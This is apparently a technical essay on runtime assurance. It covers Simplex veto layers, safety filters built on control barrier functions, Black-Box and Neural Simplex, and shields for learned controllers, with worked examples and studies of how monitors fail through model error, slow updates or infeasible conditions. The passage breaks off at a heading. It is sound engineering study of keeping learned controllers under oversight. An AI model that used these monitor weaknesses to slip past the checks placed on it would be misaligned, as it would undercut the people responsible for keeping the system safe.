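# Runtime assurance, Simplex architectures and the ethical governor: when a veto layer can be trusted

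## What a veto layer is and why engineers add one

A veto layer is a component that can block or replace a controller's action before it takes effect. Engineers add one when the controller is too complex to prove safe and the machine it controls can kill people. This practice, called runtime assurance, keeps a system safe by monitoring it in operation and overriding its controller when necessary, instead of proving the controller safe beforehand.

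The controller that nobody can verify may be a person. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who did much of the founding work on veto layers, begins his 2008 position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, with a hospital pump. After major surgery, a patient can press a button for more morphine, and the dose can be lethal. Sha points out that nobody can verify the patient, yet the pump as a whole has to be safe whatever the patient does. His second example is an aircraft whose autopilot meets Level A, the strictest level of the aviation software standard DO-178B. The flight guidance system that steers the autopilot is so complex that it can only reach Level C, but the combination still has to meet Level A.

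Engineers distinguish between verification, validation and certification. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) defines verification as determining whether a system meets its requirements ("Did we build the system right?"), validation as assessing whether it meets its users' needs ("Did we build the right system?"), and certification as determining whether it conforms to the criteria or standards for its class.

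In commercial aviation, designers have to show that the aircraft stays safe under any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", which means a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years in the air to log a billion hours, so test flights alone can't show that a controller meets this standard. If the controller is a large neural network, mathematical analysis usually can't either.

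### The four parts

The basic design divides the work among four components:

- The primary controller does the job. It may be a pilot, a conventional program or a learned policy, and nobody has fully verified it.
- The monitor watches the state of the machine and the command that the primary controller proposes, and decides whether that command is acceptable.
- The fallback is a simple, checked action or controller that can keep the machine safe, though it may do the job badly or not at all.
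- The switch sends one of the two commands, the primary controller's or the fallback's, on to the machine.

A veto layer with a verified fallback and a verified switch is a Simplex architecture. At each step, let x be the state of the machine, p the command that the primary controller proposes, and b the command that the fallback would give. The machine receives p if the monitor accepts the pair (x, p), and b otherwise.

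Suppose the machine starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. The monitor accepts p only if the fallback could still keep the machine safe afterwards. If the monitor rejects p, the fallback acts and, by assumption, keeps the machine safe. Either way, the machine ends the step in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, so the same reasoning applies to every later step. This safety argument does not depend on how the primary controller chose p.

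The design is attractive because, as Hobbs and colleagues put it, the safety proof gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. A team could replace a hand-written program with a neural network, and retrain the network every week, under the same proof. The safety guarantee depends entirely on the monitor, the fallback, the switch and the proof's model of the machine.

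Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance is meant to raise confidence, not to replace all confidence in the primary controller. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor misses one dangerous command in a thousand. If the primary controller issues a dangerous command once in a thousand hours, one gets through every million hours; if it issues one every hour, one gets through every thousand hours. The second machine is a thousand times more dangerous with the same veto layer, and both rates are far above one per billion hours. The proof that the monitor never misses applies to a model, and real machines differ from their models.

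The layer also adds components that can fail, evidence to assemble for certification and openings for an attacker. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against it where a simple controller would do the job, or where ordinary testing or exhaustive verification can establish whether the primary controller is safe.

### The sorting example

*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on Sha's, presents Sha's favourite illustration, in which a programmer named Joe has to write a sorting routine. Joe knows how to write bubble sort, which is easy but slow because its running time grows with the square of the list's length. Quicksort is much faster but harder to write, and Joe has only a 50% chance of getting it right. A correct and fast program earns an A, a correct but slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F.

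If Joe hands in bubble sort, he is certain to get a B. If he hands in quicksort alone, he is equally likely to get an A or an F. But he can also hand in both, with a few lines that run quicksort, check whether the output is in order, and run bubble sort if it isn't. He is then equally likely to get an A or a B. This method depends on checking being far less work than sorting, since checking a list takes only a single pass.

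Sha's more careful version guards against several ways the fast program could go wrong. The two programs run in separate virtual machines, so that a fault in one cannot corrupt the other. A timer stops the fast program if it takes longer than promised. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. Without that component, a faulty program could return a list of zeros, which would be useless but would pass a monitor that checked only for order.

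With the safeguards, the system gives a correct answer whatever the fast component is. Sha notes that this component could even be a human sorting by hand.

One variant has no accept-or-reject decision. In Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which summarise Sha's 2001 paper of that name, quicksort always passes its output to bubble sort, so the simpler program always produces the final output. A well-written bubble sort needs only one pass over a list that is already in order, so sorting stays fast when quicksort works correctly. The variant still needs protection against altered items and endless loops.

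Sorting is an easier problem than flying in two ways. First, a program can tell whether a list is in order, but often nobody can tell whether a steering command is the correct one. Simplex therefore uses a weaker test and checks whether the machine would still be recoverable after the command. Sha writes that the system always rejects a command that might lead to instability; "otherwise we give it the benefit of doubt". This kind of veto layer lets through many poor commands, as long as the machine can recover from them.

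The second is that when quicksort fails, bubble sort can start again from the original list, but an aircraft in a dive can't go back to where the dive began. The monitor has to act while the fallback can still recover the aircraft, so it has to predict failure.

### The Boeing 777

According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has two flight controllers. The normal one, written for the 777, is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. The secondary one uses control laws (the formulas that turn a pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces) that Boeing first developed for the 747 and that had been in service for over 25 years. Following the rule from the safety argument above, the aircraft under the normal controller should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable.

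A Boeing engineer's description of the same system fits the pattern less well. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, lists three operating modes: Normal, Secondary and Direct. The flight computers drop from Normal to Secondary when equipment failures make Normal unworkable, for example after a total loss of air data, the measurements that include airspeed. This checks the health of the equipment, not whether the next command would take the aircraft somewhere the simpler laws could not handle. Bartley also doesn't say that the secondary laws came from the 747, so that detail relies on Sha.

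The same three flight computers also calculate the commands in Normal and Secondary modes. The aircraft enters Direct mode automatically only if all three computers fail or certain other parts do, though the pilot can also select it by hand. In Direct mode, separate and mostly analogue electronics carry the pilot's inputs to the control surfaces.

The 777 is good evidence that airliner manufacturers back complex control laws with simpler ones, and that regulators accept the arrangement. It is weaker evidence for the monitor, because a check for failed equipment would not catch a normal controller that ran exactly as programmed and commanded something dangerous. That is the most important case when the primary controller is learned.

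Bartley writes that the 777 can fly for a long time in Secondary mode, its fallback. Hobbs and colleagues call this kind of fallback reversionary, meaning that it takes over and finishes the task with less finesse. A recovery controller, by contrast, performs one rescue and hands control back as soon as it can. The ground collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters is a recovery controller, and the pilot is the primary controller.

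### From factory upgrades to learned controllers

Simplex began as a response to people's fear of updating software, rather than to the danger of runaway machines. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that turned down a proven improvement to its process. The code change was small, but the technician who had written the code was gone, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production.

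The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. Sha and colleagues saw that this makes upgrades nearly impossible. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old majority outvotes them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Their solution was to let the versions differ, provided that each met the same safety requirements, and to keep a trusted one in reserve.

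The demonstration used an inverted pendulum, a rod that a computer has to keep balanced upright. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, these changes could improve the performance but not worsen it.

The audience was attacking the software, though, not the sensors. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) notes that Simplex could not have saved the early pendulum from a faulty sensor, and that a system can only withstand the failures its developers thought of. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha also consider damage to the machine itself in *RSimplex*. Such damage can change how the machine responds, and the original fallback may then no longer work.

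*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto et al., 1998) set out the design for control engineers and applied it to a semiconductor manufacturing process. Sha, a co-author, argued more generally in a 2001 paper that reliability comes from a simple core, not from many diverse versions. The broader term, runtime assurance, came later and covers much the same idea reinvented under several names. Hobbs and colleagues list emergency braking, sandboxing and safety filtering among them.

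Learned controllers have renewed interest in the Simplex design. The Neural Simplex Architecture pairs a neural network with a verified fallback, and *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) traces the development from the original Simplex through that design to a distributed version, in which each of many agents has its own veto layer. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) moves the idea from control to perception, where a learned system's mistakes often begin. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose putting Simplex around systems that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. They describe this as separating capability from authority, meaning that the learned system's proposals reach the machine only while the monitor's conditions hold. Their paper is a research agenda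 and does not yet show that the approach works.

AI agents have flown mock dogfights against a crewed fighter in the US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16. The aircraft's "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s, monitor over 200 limits. According to the trade publication The Air Current, they stayed unchanged when the aircraft received the upgrades that let it run machine-learning models. Meanwhile, according to Edwards Air Force Base, the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Kohler (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with mission systems upgrades* that in April 2026 AI agents used live infrared data to steer the jet to intercept an airborne target.

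The X-62A looks very much like an example of the promised benefit, since its controller changes rapidly under an old veto layer. But FlightGlobal notes that a safety pilot is always on board, so the aircraft has never had to rely on its automatic layer alone.

### A veto on lethal force

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed a veto layer for autonomous weapons, called the ethical governor. It would suppress any lethal action that did not satisfy encoded laws of war and rules of engagement (a military's orders about when its forces may fire). The weapon's targeting software is the primary controller, the governor is the monitor, and the fallback is to hold fire. If the comparison holds, a military could put very complex software in charge of a weapon and rely on a small component that experts can check to show that the weapon is lawful. But the pendulum's monitor needed only positions and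 angles, while the governor would have to judge whether an attack is lawful. Under what conditions can a veto layer be trusted, and does a veto on lethal force meet them?

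## Find the safe region and choose how to override

Before building a Simplex monitor, engineers have to work out which states the fallback can handle and choose what the layer does at the edge of that region. It can hand the machine over to the fallback or adjust the primary controller's command just enough to keep the machine inside.

### The constraint set and the safe set

Hobbs and colleagues write each safety rule as an inequality, φ(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state of the machine. In one of their examples a wingman has to stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft, so φ is the distance between the two aircraft minus 30. The constraint set contains every state in which no rule is being broken at this moment:

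C_A = {x : φ_i(x) ≥ 0 for every rule i}

A state can satisfy every rule and still make a violation unavoidable, because the constraint set doesn't account for momentum or the limits of the controls. For example, if the wingman is 31 metres from the leader and closing fast, no turn or climb will prevent a violation a moment later.

The safe set takes both into account. It is a part of the constraint set that the machine, once inside, never leaves:

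if x(t₀) is in C_S, then x(t) is in C_S for all t ≥ t₀, where C_S lies within C_A

Control engineers call this property forward invariance. It depends on both the machine and its controller, so a state may be safe under a fallback that brakes hard and unsafe under one that brakes gently. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any controller could achieve, given what the machine can physically do. A machine that starts outside it will eventually break a rule under any controller.

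Engineers can rarely compute the viability kernel of a complicated machine exactly, so they usually use a smaller set that they can prove is safe. This reduces performance, because the layer steps in earlier than necessary. A set that is too large is much worse, because it includes states from which the machine cannot recover.

### A vehicle heading for a wall

The standard example is a vehicle driving straight at a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall in metres and v its speed towards the wall in metres per second. The controller commands an acceleration u between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle), in metres per second squared. The only rule is d ≥ 0.

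Under full braking the vehicle needs v²/2 metres to stop, so it can stop in time if d is at least v²/2. Doubling both sides gives the test for the safe set:

h = 2d − v² ≥ 0

At 8 metres and 4 m/s, h is exactly 0 and the vehicle can only just stop. At 8 metres and 5 m/s it hasn't broken any rule, but h is −9, and even with the brakes fully on it will hit the wall at 3 m/s. (A vehicle that is standing still or reversing away only needs d ≥ 0.)

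A monitor that checks only at intervals would act too late if it waited for h to reach 0. Suppose it checks every 0.5 seconds and the primary controller always proposes full throttle. At 8 metres and 3.5 m/s, h is 3.75, still well above 0. But one more period of full throttle would leave the vehicle 6.125 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes 8 metres, so the fallback has to take over now.

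When the vehicle is 8 metres from the wall and moving at 3 m/s, the monitor can still wait. After another half-second of full throttle, the vehicle would be 6.375 metres from the wall, moving at 3.5 m/s, and would need 6.125 metres to stop. At the next check the fallback takes over, and the vehicle stops 25 centimetres from the wall.

The monitor therefore has to test whether the proposed command would lead to a state in the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues call this a probe step. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same braking formula for a small rover, but adds 20 centimetres of clearance and a 1-centimetre allowance for obstacles that stick out between the rover's distance sensors.

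Basic physics gives the next value of h for the wall, but for most machines it has to be estimated. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) give a general method in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. Their monitor extrapolates h over one control period from its current value and rates of change (a Taylor expansion), then subtracts an upper bound on the extrapolation error. It switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less, or if the state is so near the edge of its normal operating range that the error bound might stop being valid.

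They tested the recipe on a simulated solar inverter whose voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts, using a dummy primary controller that kept pushing the voltage up. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched after 127.4 steps on average. Without it, the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2 steps. At 3.2 milliseconds a step, the monitor switched about 9 milliseconds before the violation would have occurred. So an automatically derived switching rule can include an error bound without switching much earlier than necessary, at least against a steady drift in a well-modelled system.

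### Trimming the command instead of replacing it

Switching is abrupt. At 8 metres from the wall, the vehicle gets full throttle at 3 m/s and full braking at 3.5 m/s. A safety filter responds more gradually. It passes on whichever command is closest to the proposed one among those that meet a condition, and the condition limits how quickly h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −h

The value of h is allowed to fall quickly deep inside the safe set, where it is large, but not at all at the edge, where it is 0.

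For the vehicle, d shrinks at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u. That gives dh/dt = −2v − 2vu = −2v(1 + u). Putting this into the condition and rearranging gives a ceiling on the acceleration:

u ≤ h/(2v) − 1

At 8 metres and 3 m/s, h is 7 and the ceiling is 7/6 − 1, or about 0.17. The filter reduces full throttle to 0.17. If the primary controller had commanded 0.1, or any amount of braking, the filter would have passed it through unchanged.

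This table compares the two methods at 8 metres from the wall, when the primary controller proposes full throttle and the monitor checks every 0.5 seconds:

| Speed (m/s) | h now | h after 0.5 s of full throttle | Command under switching | Command under filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 7.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 9.75 | 4.25 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 3.5 | 3.75 | −3.75 | −1 | −0.46 |
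| 4 | 0 | −8.5 | −1 | −1 |

The filter begins to interfere at a lower speed than the switch but interferes less at first. Hobbs and colleagues simulated the wall problem with ten checks a second and also found that the filters were slightly more conservative than the switches and intervened more smoothly.

A function h is a control barrier function if the machine's controls can always keep dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α can be any function that is zero at zero and increases with h. The main theorem in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) is that if such a function exists, the controls can keep the machine in the safe set. In the simple case where α(h) = h, h can't shrink faster than a rate equal to its own size, so after t seconds it is still at least h(0)e^(−t), which approaches zero but never reaches it. The wall's h qualifies because full braking makes dh/dt exactly 0, which satisfies the condition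 everywhere in the safe set.

When a machine has several controls, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step. It minimises the squared difference between the command it sends and the proposed one, subject to the barrier condition. If the machine's response is linear in its controls, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

Engineers can adjust how early the filter acts. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) does this for controllers that act in discrete steps, using a single number s between 0 and 1, the fraction of its present value that h may lose in one step. With s = 1, h may fall all the way to zero, so the test is the same as the probe step. With s near 0, the filter allows almost no loss of margin and intervenes early. At 8 metres and 3 m/s, the filter allows full throttle with s = 1 but cuts it to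 about 0.15 with s = 0.5. Switching and filtering can therefore use the same test, though they respond differently when a command fails it.

Authors define "runtime assurance" differently. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of safety for systems that learn to predict their surroundings, reserves the term for designs that switch to a trusted backup and treats safety filters as separate. Hobbs and colleagues use the term for both.

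### Where filters go wrong

The guarantee depends on a good choice of h, and the obvious choice is often a bad one. For the vehicle, whose rule is d ≥ 0, the obvious choice is h = d. This is a bad choice because d changes at the rate −v, whatever the throttle is doing at that instant. The acceleration u doesn't appear in the condition, so the filter has nothing to adjust.

Engineers can work around this by applying the condition twice, which is called a high-order control barrier function. In its simplest form, they first require v ≤ d, and then limit how fast the gap between d and v may close. For the vehicle, this gives u ≤ d − 2v. But at 8 metres and 4 m/s, the upper limit on u is 0, so the filter would let the vehicle coast when only full braking can save it. After coasting for one second, the vehicle would be at 4 metres, still moving at 4 m/s. The filter would then require a braking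 command of at least −4 in strength, but the brakes can only deliver −1, so the optimisation problem has no solution.

Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study this failure, in which the safety condition conflicts with the actuators' limits. For linear systems, they show how to compute the region where a solution exists and how to certify that the filter will continue to have one. They also identify cases where retuning the filter cannot help. Their examples include an aircraft and the double integrator, the control engineer's name for the vehicle-and-wall model. Anyone reviewing a filter should ask for this kind of certificate and for an account of what the filter does when it finds no solution. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for that case.

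Slow updates cause a different problem, because the barrier condition applies to a single instant but a digital controller holds each command until the next update. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) points out that satisfying the condition only when it is checked does not guarantee safety. At 8 metres and 3 m/s, the trimmed command of 0.17 is harmless if the filter updates every half-second. If it updated every 1.5 seconds, the vehicle would be 3.3 metres from the wall at the next update and need 5.3 metres to stop.

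The remedy is an extra margin large enough to extend the guarantee to the time between checks, though a larger margin calls for stronger control action. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) applies the condition to the value of h predicted for the end of the period and adds a margin that grows with the length of the period.

A filter can also keep a machine safe while preventing it from doing its job. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) considers primary controllers that would always reach their target without a filter. With one added, the machine may settle somewhere else, circle endlessly or drift away without limit. For example, when a robot's target lies directly behind a pillar, the controller pushes the robot forward, the filter cancels the push, and the robot stands still in front of the pillar.

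Some designers compromise between switching and filtering by sending the machine a weighted average of the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight near the edge of the safe region. Averaging can be dangerous. If one controller would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the average goes straight into it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) that commands can cancel out in this way and that such blends are hard to prove safe.

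### Map the region beforehand or simulate the way out

The formula h = 2d − v² is an explicit description of the safe set. It is worked out in advance, so the monitor only has to plug in numbers. The alternative, which Hobbs and colleagues call the implicit approach, is to simulate the fallback while the machine is running. After the probe step, the monitor computes the path the machine would follow under the fallback and checks that it breaks no rule.

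A simulation covers a finite time, but the guarantee has to hold indefinitely. The simulated path must therefore end in a backup set, a small region in which the machine is already known to be safe for as long as the model holds. For the vehicle, the backup set is standing still in front of the wall. A drone can hover or land. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but it can fly a loiter circle that is clear of obstacles, and a spacecraft can coast in an orbit that keeps its distance from other craft. An aircraft in a loiter circle eventually runs out of fuel, so someone has to act before then.

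The simulation must be long enough for the vehicle to reach the backup set. Starting at 4 m/s, the vehicle takes 4 seconds to stop. If the monitor simulates only 3 seconds, the path ends outside the backup set with the vehicle still moving at 1 m/s, so the monitor has to reject the command even if there is plenty of room. A longer simulation avoids these unnecessary rejections, but it takes more computing time and its errors grow over the longer period. A larger backup set allows a shorter simulation because the vehicle can reach it sooner.

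Explicit sets are quick to check but hard to find for machines with many variables, and the ones engineers find are often much smaller than the true safe set. Simulation works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, because a new obstacle only changes the inputs. Computers usually check a simulated path at separate points, so the path could break a rule between them. Engineers can deal with this by spacing the points more closely or using a tighter limit.

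In the preprint by Hobbs and colleagues, activation conditions (23) and (24) are reversed. Condition (23) turns the fallback on when h is at or above a small threshold, but it should do so when h is at or below it. Condition (24) turns the fallback on when the simulated recovery succeeds, but it should do so when the recovery fails. Implemented as written, (23) would make the vehicle brake far from the wall and obey the throttle close to it. Both the explanation around the formulas and the later algorithms state the conditions correctly.

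Simulating a single path assumes that the monitor's state estimate and model are exact. To allow for error, the monitor can instead compute a reachable set, which contains every state that the machine could get into given the uncertainty. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) applies this method on board a one-tenth-scale racing car. If the car's reachable set overlaps an obstacle or that of a rival car, a safety controller takes over. The rival's set is computed on the assumption that it holds its speed and direction for a short time, so the guarantee may not hold if the rival brakes or swerves, as racing drivers tend to do.

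### A fallback that nobody has verified

Classical Simplex needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance, and for many machines nobody knows how to build one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop this requirement. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control.) In their design, the monitor always holds a complete plan that it has already checked. Each step goes as follows:

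1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback, which may be a neural network, proposes a whole sequence of commands that starts with that one and is meant to end somewhere safe.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence. If it is safe for ever, the monitor stores it in place of the old plan.
4. The machine carries out the first command of whichever plan the monitor now holds.

For the vehicle at 8 metres and 3 m/s, a suitable sequence would be half a second of full throttle followed by braking to a stop. At the next step, any sequence that began with more throttle would hit the wall. The monitor would reject it and carry out the next command in the stored plan, which is to brake.

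Mehmood and colleagues prove that if the first plan is safe and the monitor accepts only safe plans, the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do. This holds even if the fallback proposes an invalid plan or none. If the monitor runs out of time, it abandons the check and follows the stored plan.

A monitor that rejected everything would satisfy this theorem. Musau and colleagues note that a safe switch is easy to design in Simplex generally, because it can use the safety controller all the time. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about what they call transparency. If every command from the primary controller is recoverable, and the fallback and the monitor each find a safe plan whenever one exists, then the primary controller's command always goes through. The first theorem holds for any fallback, but the second requires a good one, so a poor fallback reduces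 performance rather than safety.

Mehmood and colleagues' main test simulated groups of F-16 fighters that start evenly spaced around a circle and head for the centre. The primary controller flies each aircraft straight across. The fallback comes from neural networks that compress the logic of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Most analysis of ACAS Xu has covered only two aircraft at a time. The initial plan is for every aircraft to fly in clockwise circles for ever. The minimum separation is 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision.

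With three aircraft, the neural networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, while the closest approach under Black-Box Simplex was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, which required large detours, while Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet. With fifteen, the networks alone were unsafe again. Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart, and they flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

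The monitor is designed to let the primary controller use all the available room, so a margin of half a foot doesn't mean the system nearly failed. But the result shows how much the design depends on its model. The monitor's predictions and the simulated aircraft used the same equations, whereas a real aircraft that deviated from its prediction by one foot would have broken the limit. The 1,500 feet therefore has to include an allowance for model error.

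The simulation may also be too slow for a real system. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If a single processor simulated fifteen aircraft in turn, it would cover only about seven seconds of flight in each two-second decision period, but the aircraft need well over a minute to cross the circle. A real system would need parallel processors or faster code. Without them, it would run out of time and stay safe by following old plans, which defeats the purpose.

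The team also tested the monitor under uncertainty, using seven simulated ground robots. Computing the reachable sets took about 1.5 milliseconds with sensor noise and 2 milliseconds with random disturbances to the motion. But the robots' equations are linear, which makes their reachable sets much easier to compute than an F-16's.

### Safe regions that change with the road ahead

Jäger and colleagues combine the two approaches by computing safe regions in advance and choosing among them while the robot drives. Their delivery robot has to stay within 1 metre of its path. How well a fallback can recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so a single safe region that covers every possible bend has to be small. They instead divide the range of curvatures into bins and compute a safe region for each one, which took about 100 minutes for one version of the fallback. While the robot drives,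 the monitor estimates the curvature of the path ahead, selects the bins that apply, and accepts a command only if the predicted state lies in the safe region of every selected bin.

They also use two fallbacks. The slower one drives at 1 m/s and can recover from a wider range of states. The faster one drives at 1.5 m/s and gets the robot back to its path sooner. The slower one can start the recovery and hand over to the faster one when the robot is close enough to the path. In simulation, this modestly increased how far the primary controller could drift from the path before the layer stepped in, to an average of 0.44 metres, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the fallbacks on their own.

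The experiments on look-ahead are more important. Jäger and colleagues reversed the primary controller's steering and measured how far the robot strayed. They first tested this in a simulation that used the same equations as their proof. Looking one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, as the theory predicts, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres in 4,000 runs.

The next tests used Gazebo, a more realistic simulator, with wheel slip and sensor noise added. With a look-ahead of one period, the robot strayed by up to 3.3 metres, and even five periods were not enough. Ten periods kept it within the limit. The physical robot strayed by up to 11.4 metres with a look-ahead of one period. Ten periods worked with either fallback alone but failed narrowly in two of the three tests that used both. Only fifteen periods, or 0.75 seconds, kept the robot within the limit in every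 configuration, with a worst deviation of 0.68 metres.

The proof was correct, but the robot still left its path by 11 metres because the proof assumed that its wheels don't slip and that it responds to commands at once. In the example of the vehicle and the wall, a small error in the model is enough to cause a collision. If the brakes deliver 0.8 m/s² instead of 1, a vehicle travelling at 3.5 m/s, 6.375 metres from the wall, needs almost 7.7 metres to stop, so it hits the wall after being "proved" safe. Damare and colleagues could rely on looking one step ahead because their model's voltages matched their power-system simulator's to within about 0.2%, but they did not test on physical equipment.

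The rigorous way to deal with this, described by Hobbs and colleagues, is to put a bounded disturbance into the model and require the safety condition to hold in the worst case. For the vehicle, that would mean assuming brakes of 0.8 m/s² and using h = 1.6d − v². The other way is to extend the look-ahead until the tests go well. Jäger and colleagues did this, and they say they would like to replace it with a proof that includes slip, delays and limits on acceleration. Until then, the fifteen periods are a test result for one robot on the paths they tried, and a different floor or a heavier load might need another number.

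In the last test, a neural network that had learned to imitate a human driver steered the robot around an urban track, with a look-ahead of twelve periods. Over three runs the robot strayed by at most 0.41 metres, and the layer stepped in briefly about once per run. Its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average, against a control period of 50 milliseconds. The slowest took 4.13 milliseconds, which still left ample time but was almost 150 times the average. The team can't yet explain the gap, and a safety case must account for the worst-case time.

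### When several monitors disagree

Most machines have more than one safety rule to follow. An aircraft may have to avoid the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace, with a separate monitor and fallback for each. The combination can be unsafe even if every monitor and fallback is correct. Suppose the vehicle heading for the wall has a lorry close behind it. Avoiding the wall requires hard braking, but avoiding a collision with the lorry rules it out. The vehicle may be able to follow either rule alone but not both. In general, the overlap of two safe sets is not necessarily a safe set.

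Hobbs and colleagues describe two solutions from aviation. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System handles the ground and other aircraft together, so it can reject a manoeuvre that would avoid a mid-air collision but hit a hillside. It finds better manoeuvres than separate systems would, but it costs much more and takes longer to develop. The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture keeps the monitors separate, which makes each one easier to verify and replace. When they conflict, it deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it may enter forbidden airspace to avoid the ground.

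That ranking is a judgement about which rule matters more, and somebody has to make it before the flight. The ranking also moves much of the burden of proof from the individual monitors to the component that chooses between them. Rules can conflict in a filter too, because each rule adds a condition to its optimisation problem, and with enough conditions there may be no command that satisfies them all.

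### Handing control back

After a veto, the layer needs a rule for when the primary controller can resume. An unlatched layer returns control as soon as the monitor would accept the primary controller's commands again. A latched layer keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time, a particular state or a human decision. The F-16's ground collision system, for example, holds its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

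The vehicle example shows what can happen without a latch. The fallback has brought the vehicle to rest 25 centimetres from the wall, and the primary controller is still proposing full throttle. The monitor calculates that half a second of throttle would leave the vehicle 12.5 centimetres from the wall at 0.5 m/s, just enough room to stop, and accepts the command. The vehicle lurches forward, brakes, and comes to rest touching the wall, which breaks no rule but which no passenger would call safe.

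Rapid switching back and forth, called chatter, wears out actuators, interrupts other equipment and gives passengers a rough ride. Hobbs and colleagues present filters as a remedy because a filter's commands change smoothly with the state. But Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a weakness of filters, since small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the constraint on and off. Both can be right, because the ceiling u ≤ h/(2v) − 1 changes smoothly as the vehicle approaches the wall, but a noisy estimate of d or v makes the ceiling jump.

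With switching, the usual cure is to make the release condition stricter than the takeover condition. For example, when the rover of Phan and colleagues is moving at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 41 centimetres. The primary controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 centimetres away, which guarantees at least four more steps without a veto. Damare and colleagues release control when h is large enough to last several steps at its current rate of change. A poor release rule makes the ride worse but can't make the machine unsafe, because the monitor still checks every command after the release.

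In early Simplex systems, a primary controller that proposed an unrecoverable command stayed off until a person turned it back on. Phan and colleagues wanted to return control automatically, but there was little point if the controller would repeat its mistake. Their Neural Simplex Architecture therefore retrains the controller, a neural network, while the fallback is in charge. At each step, the network proposes a command, which the machine does not carry out. A simulation works out what the command would have done, and the training algorithm penalises it if it is unrecoverable.

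The fallback had to take over in 456 of 10,000 simulated rover runs, which provided about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues tested the network without its veto layer from 1,000 starting points, before and after retraining. The number of runs that reached a point where the layer would have stepped in fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Extending the original training by 3 million samples helped less than those 71,000 updates, probably because the updates came from situations the network handled badly.

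A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The controller can't take insulin back, so the fallback can only turn off the pump, and the monitor has to catch an overdose before it happens. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

Retraining reduces the number of dangerous commands an imperfect monitor can miss, but it doesn't make the veto layer more reliable. The result depends heavily on how the training treats a veto. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance an inverted pendulum in two ways. In the first, the layer replaced every unrecoverable command with one from the fallback, and the training algorithm learned only from the replacement. This kept the pendulum safe throughout training. In the second, the algorithm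 received the original command with a heavy penalty. Each network then had 1,000 test runs. Networks trained the first way proposed an unrecoverable command in every run, so they still needed the veto layer, while those trained the second way never proposed one.

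## Shield a learned policy

Phan and colleagues trained their networks by reinforcement learning. In this method, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. Because the agent learns by trying actions, it will also try dangerous ones unless something stops it.

A shield is a veto layer for such an agent. Its designers supply a safety rule and a model of the environment, and an algorithm works out which actions to block. The designers don't derive a formula for the safe set or write a fallback controller.

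### From a rule to a shield

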